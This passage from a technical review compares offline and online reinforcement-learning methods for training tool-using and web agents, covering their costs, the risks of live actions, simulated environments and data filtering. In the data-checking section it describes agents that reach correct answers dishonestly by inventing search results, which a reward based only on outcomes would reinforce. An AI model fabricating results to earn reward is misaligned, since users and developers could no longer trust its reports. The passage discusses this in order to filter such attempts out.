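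In a further analysis on command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probabilities than its own. But over the trained model's whole successful attempts, the trained model's log-probability was about 228 higher than the untrained model's, compared with 26 higher over the untrained model's attempts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training teaches a model to string plausible actions together reliably. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model usually gives its own text a higher probability than another model does. The total also included the written reasoning, so part of the difference may reflect wording.

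The study did not test DPO, so it does not show whether preference training could teach recovery equally well. The type of stored data probably matters, because expert trajectories contain few mistakes. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that Agentic-DPO cannot learn from situations that only the agent's own behaviour would produce. They expect online training to help on tasks that need exploration far beyond the expert data.

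As a small substitute for real mistakes, Agentic-DPO inserts a wrong tool call and an error message before the expert's next action in some histories. Removing these histories lowered the 2B model's accuracy on reworded StableToolBench tasks from 85.5% to 78.5%. But the inserted mistake doesn't change the environment, so the right next action stays the same. A real mistake may require a new plan. For example, an agent that has selected the wrong restaurant has to go back before it can continue.

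A replay buffer of the agent's own attempts contains its mistakes and sometimes successful recoveries. The agent should therefore learn more about recovery from the buffer than from expert data, as long as the agent still makes similar mistakes.

### The cost of live attempts

*OffSeeker* reports that 50 GRPO updates cost about $350 in total search fees and that each update took 20 to 30 minutes. Each update used 128 questions with eight attempts per question, so the whole run made 51,200 attempts, at less than one cent in search fees per attempt.

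Computing probably cost much more. The run used 64 GPUs for 17 to 25 hours, which comes to $2,100 to $3,200 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The paper's cost argument is stronger for longer runs. The paper estimates that search fees alone exceeded $2,900 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive.

The same comparison lists OffSeeker's search cost as zero because it counts only online training, but OffSeeker's stored data also came from the live web. The 33,000 SFT trajectories and the attempts behind 21,000 preference pairs total at least 54,000 attempts, about as many as in the GRPO run. Off-policy training saves money when developers reuse the stored attempts, for example to try ten values of β, whereas ten GRPO runs would need about half a million new attempts. Running many attempts at once during online training can also exceed a search provider's limits, and the failed searches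 then disturb training.

On a site where actions have lasting effects, the harm from live attempts may matter more than their financial cost. Chen and colleagues give the example of deleting an item from a real website and point out that most environments cannot be reliably reset. If the booking agent succeeded 67% of the time, as Agent Q's agent did after SFT, a run of 51,200 live attempts would make about 34,000 real reservations. Failed attempts could also do harm, by booking the wrong date or changing somebody's account.

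Off-policy training avoids this risk only if the data already exist. A developer who fills a replay buffer with new live attempts takes the same risk on each attempt, although fewer attempts may be enough. Agentic-DPO avoids more of the risk because it never carries out the actions it compares, but it needs expert trajectories to start from.

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent riskier to use. If much of its advantage comes from correcting mistakes, that advantage helps little on tasks where the first mistake does harm. During GRPO training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a problem for financial and database operations.

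They suggest varying the turn limit during training, so that the agent cannot always count on having time to repair an error. On FrozenLake, this raised GRPO's pass@8 from 28.7% to 37.6% when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and slightly improved the result with all turns. Varying the limit improves early decisions, but the agent doesn't learn from it which mistakes are permanent.

### Fresh attempts from a simulator

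A simulator lets an agent explore without touching the real site. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* introduces DreamGym, which uses a language model to simulate the environment. Given the agent's action, the model reasons about the consequences and generates the next page and the reward. A replay buffer supplies similar past experiences as examples. The stored data improve the simulator, while the policy trains on new attempts. Without the buffer, one agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 59.2%.

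GRPO inside DreamGym averaged 63.8% on WebShop, almost the same as GRPO on the real environment. Adding 5,000 real transitions afterwards raised the average to 72.5%, above the 64.4% that GRPO had reached with 80,000. On WebArena, training in the simulator reached 11.7%, against 6.5% for GRPO on the real sites. (The paper's text describes success rates above 30% on WebArena, but its results table has none higher than 14.5%.)

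The weak result on the real WebArena sites was partly due to practical problems. The experimenters could run only four sessions at a time and had to restart the servers by hand, and the benchmark scored some attempts wrongly. On-policy training may look worse than it is when it has too few reliable attempts to learn from.

DreamGym still needs real data to train its simulator. It used 3,600 recorded attempts for WebShop and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps per attempt, that is roughly as many transitions as DPO used. In this experiment, recorded attempts were far more useful for building a simulator than for training the agent directly with DPO.

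A simulator can also be wrong, for example by confirming a booking that the real site would refuse. The paper proves a minimum improvement in the real environment, and this minimum falls as the simulator's errors grow. For a task of about 14 steps scored 0 or 1, an error of 1% in predicting the next page lowers the minimum by about 7, although the success rate can rise by at most 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a booking agent, and only tests on the real site can show whether the training transfers.

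### Checking data before training

Developers have time to check stored attempts for problems. *OffSeeker* checks its SFT trajectories for failed tool calls, incorrect format, unsuitable length, wrong answers and poor reasoning. The reasoning check uses a language model to find attempts that reach the right answer dishonestly or by luck, such as by inventing search results. If the reward depended only on the final answer, GRPO would make these attempts more likely in the next batch.

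Developers can add such checks to online training, but the checks must run on every batch, which leaves no time for people to read the attempts. With a fixed buffer, a developer who finds a fault in the scorer can correct the labels and train again from the start. After a GRPO run, the fault has already influenced which attempts the agent made, and relabelling them does not remove that influence.

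Filtering can also remove useful experience. OffSeeker discards any trajectory with an empty or failed tool result, on the grounds that the agent usually didn't cause the failure. But a deployed agent will encounter such failures too, and only trajectories that recover from them show it how to respond. A better filter would keep a trajectory if the agent noticed the error and handled it correctly.

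### Which tasks suit which method

Stored pairs suit tasks where recorded histories already contain the important decisions and each decision has few good answers. Customer service with a fixed set of tools is close to this, and Agentic-DPO matched GRPO there. Stored pairs also suit work with permanent consequences, such as payments or changes to a live database, if the records come from competent people or agents. Even then, refreshing the rejected actions is easy, because the current model only has to write an action, not carry it out.

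On-policy training, which learns from fresh attempts, suits tasks that a developer can easily reset and automatically score, such as programming against unit tests or shopping in a simulated store. It especially suits long tasks in which the agent reaches states that no recorded trajectory covers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes GRPO as quickly becoming the standard method for agents, and the evidence supports using it for these tasks. The agent also needs enough turns in deployment to benefit from what it learned about recovering from mistakes.

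Web research falls between these cases. Exploration is slow and expensive but mostly harmless, because searching and reading rarely change anything on the sites. With OffSeeker's approach, a small team can train a good agent on data it can reuse. A team that can afford online training may do much better on the hardest searches, as WebSailor-v2 did, but DeepDive's results show that the extra spending can also bring very little improvement.

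Most of the booking agent's actions before the last step harmlessly fill in a form, but pressing the reserve button has a permanent effect. A developer could block the button during training and score the completed form instead, which would make new attempts much safer. The agent would still have to use stored data or a copy of the site to learn what to do after pressing the button.
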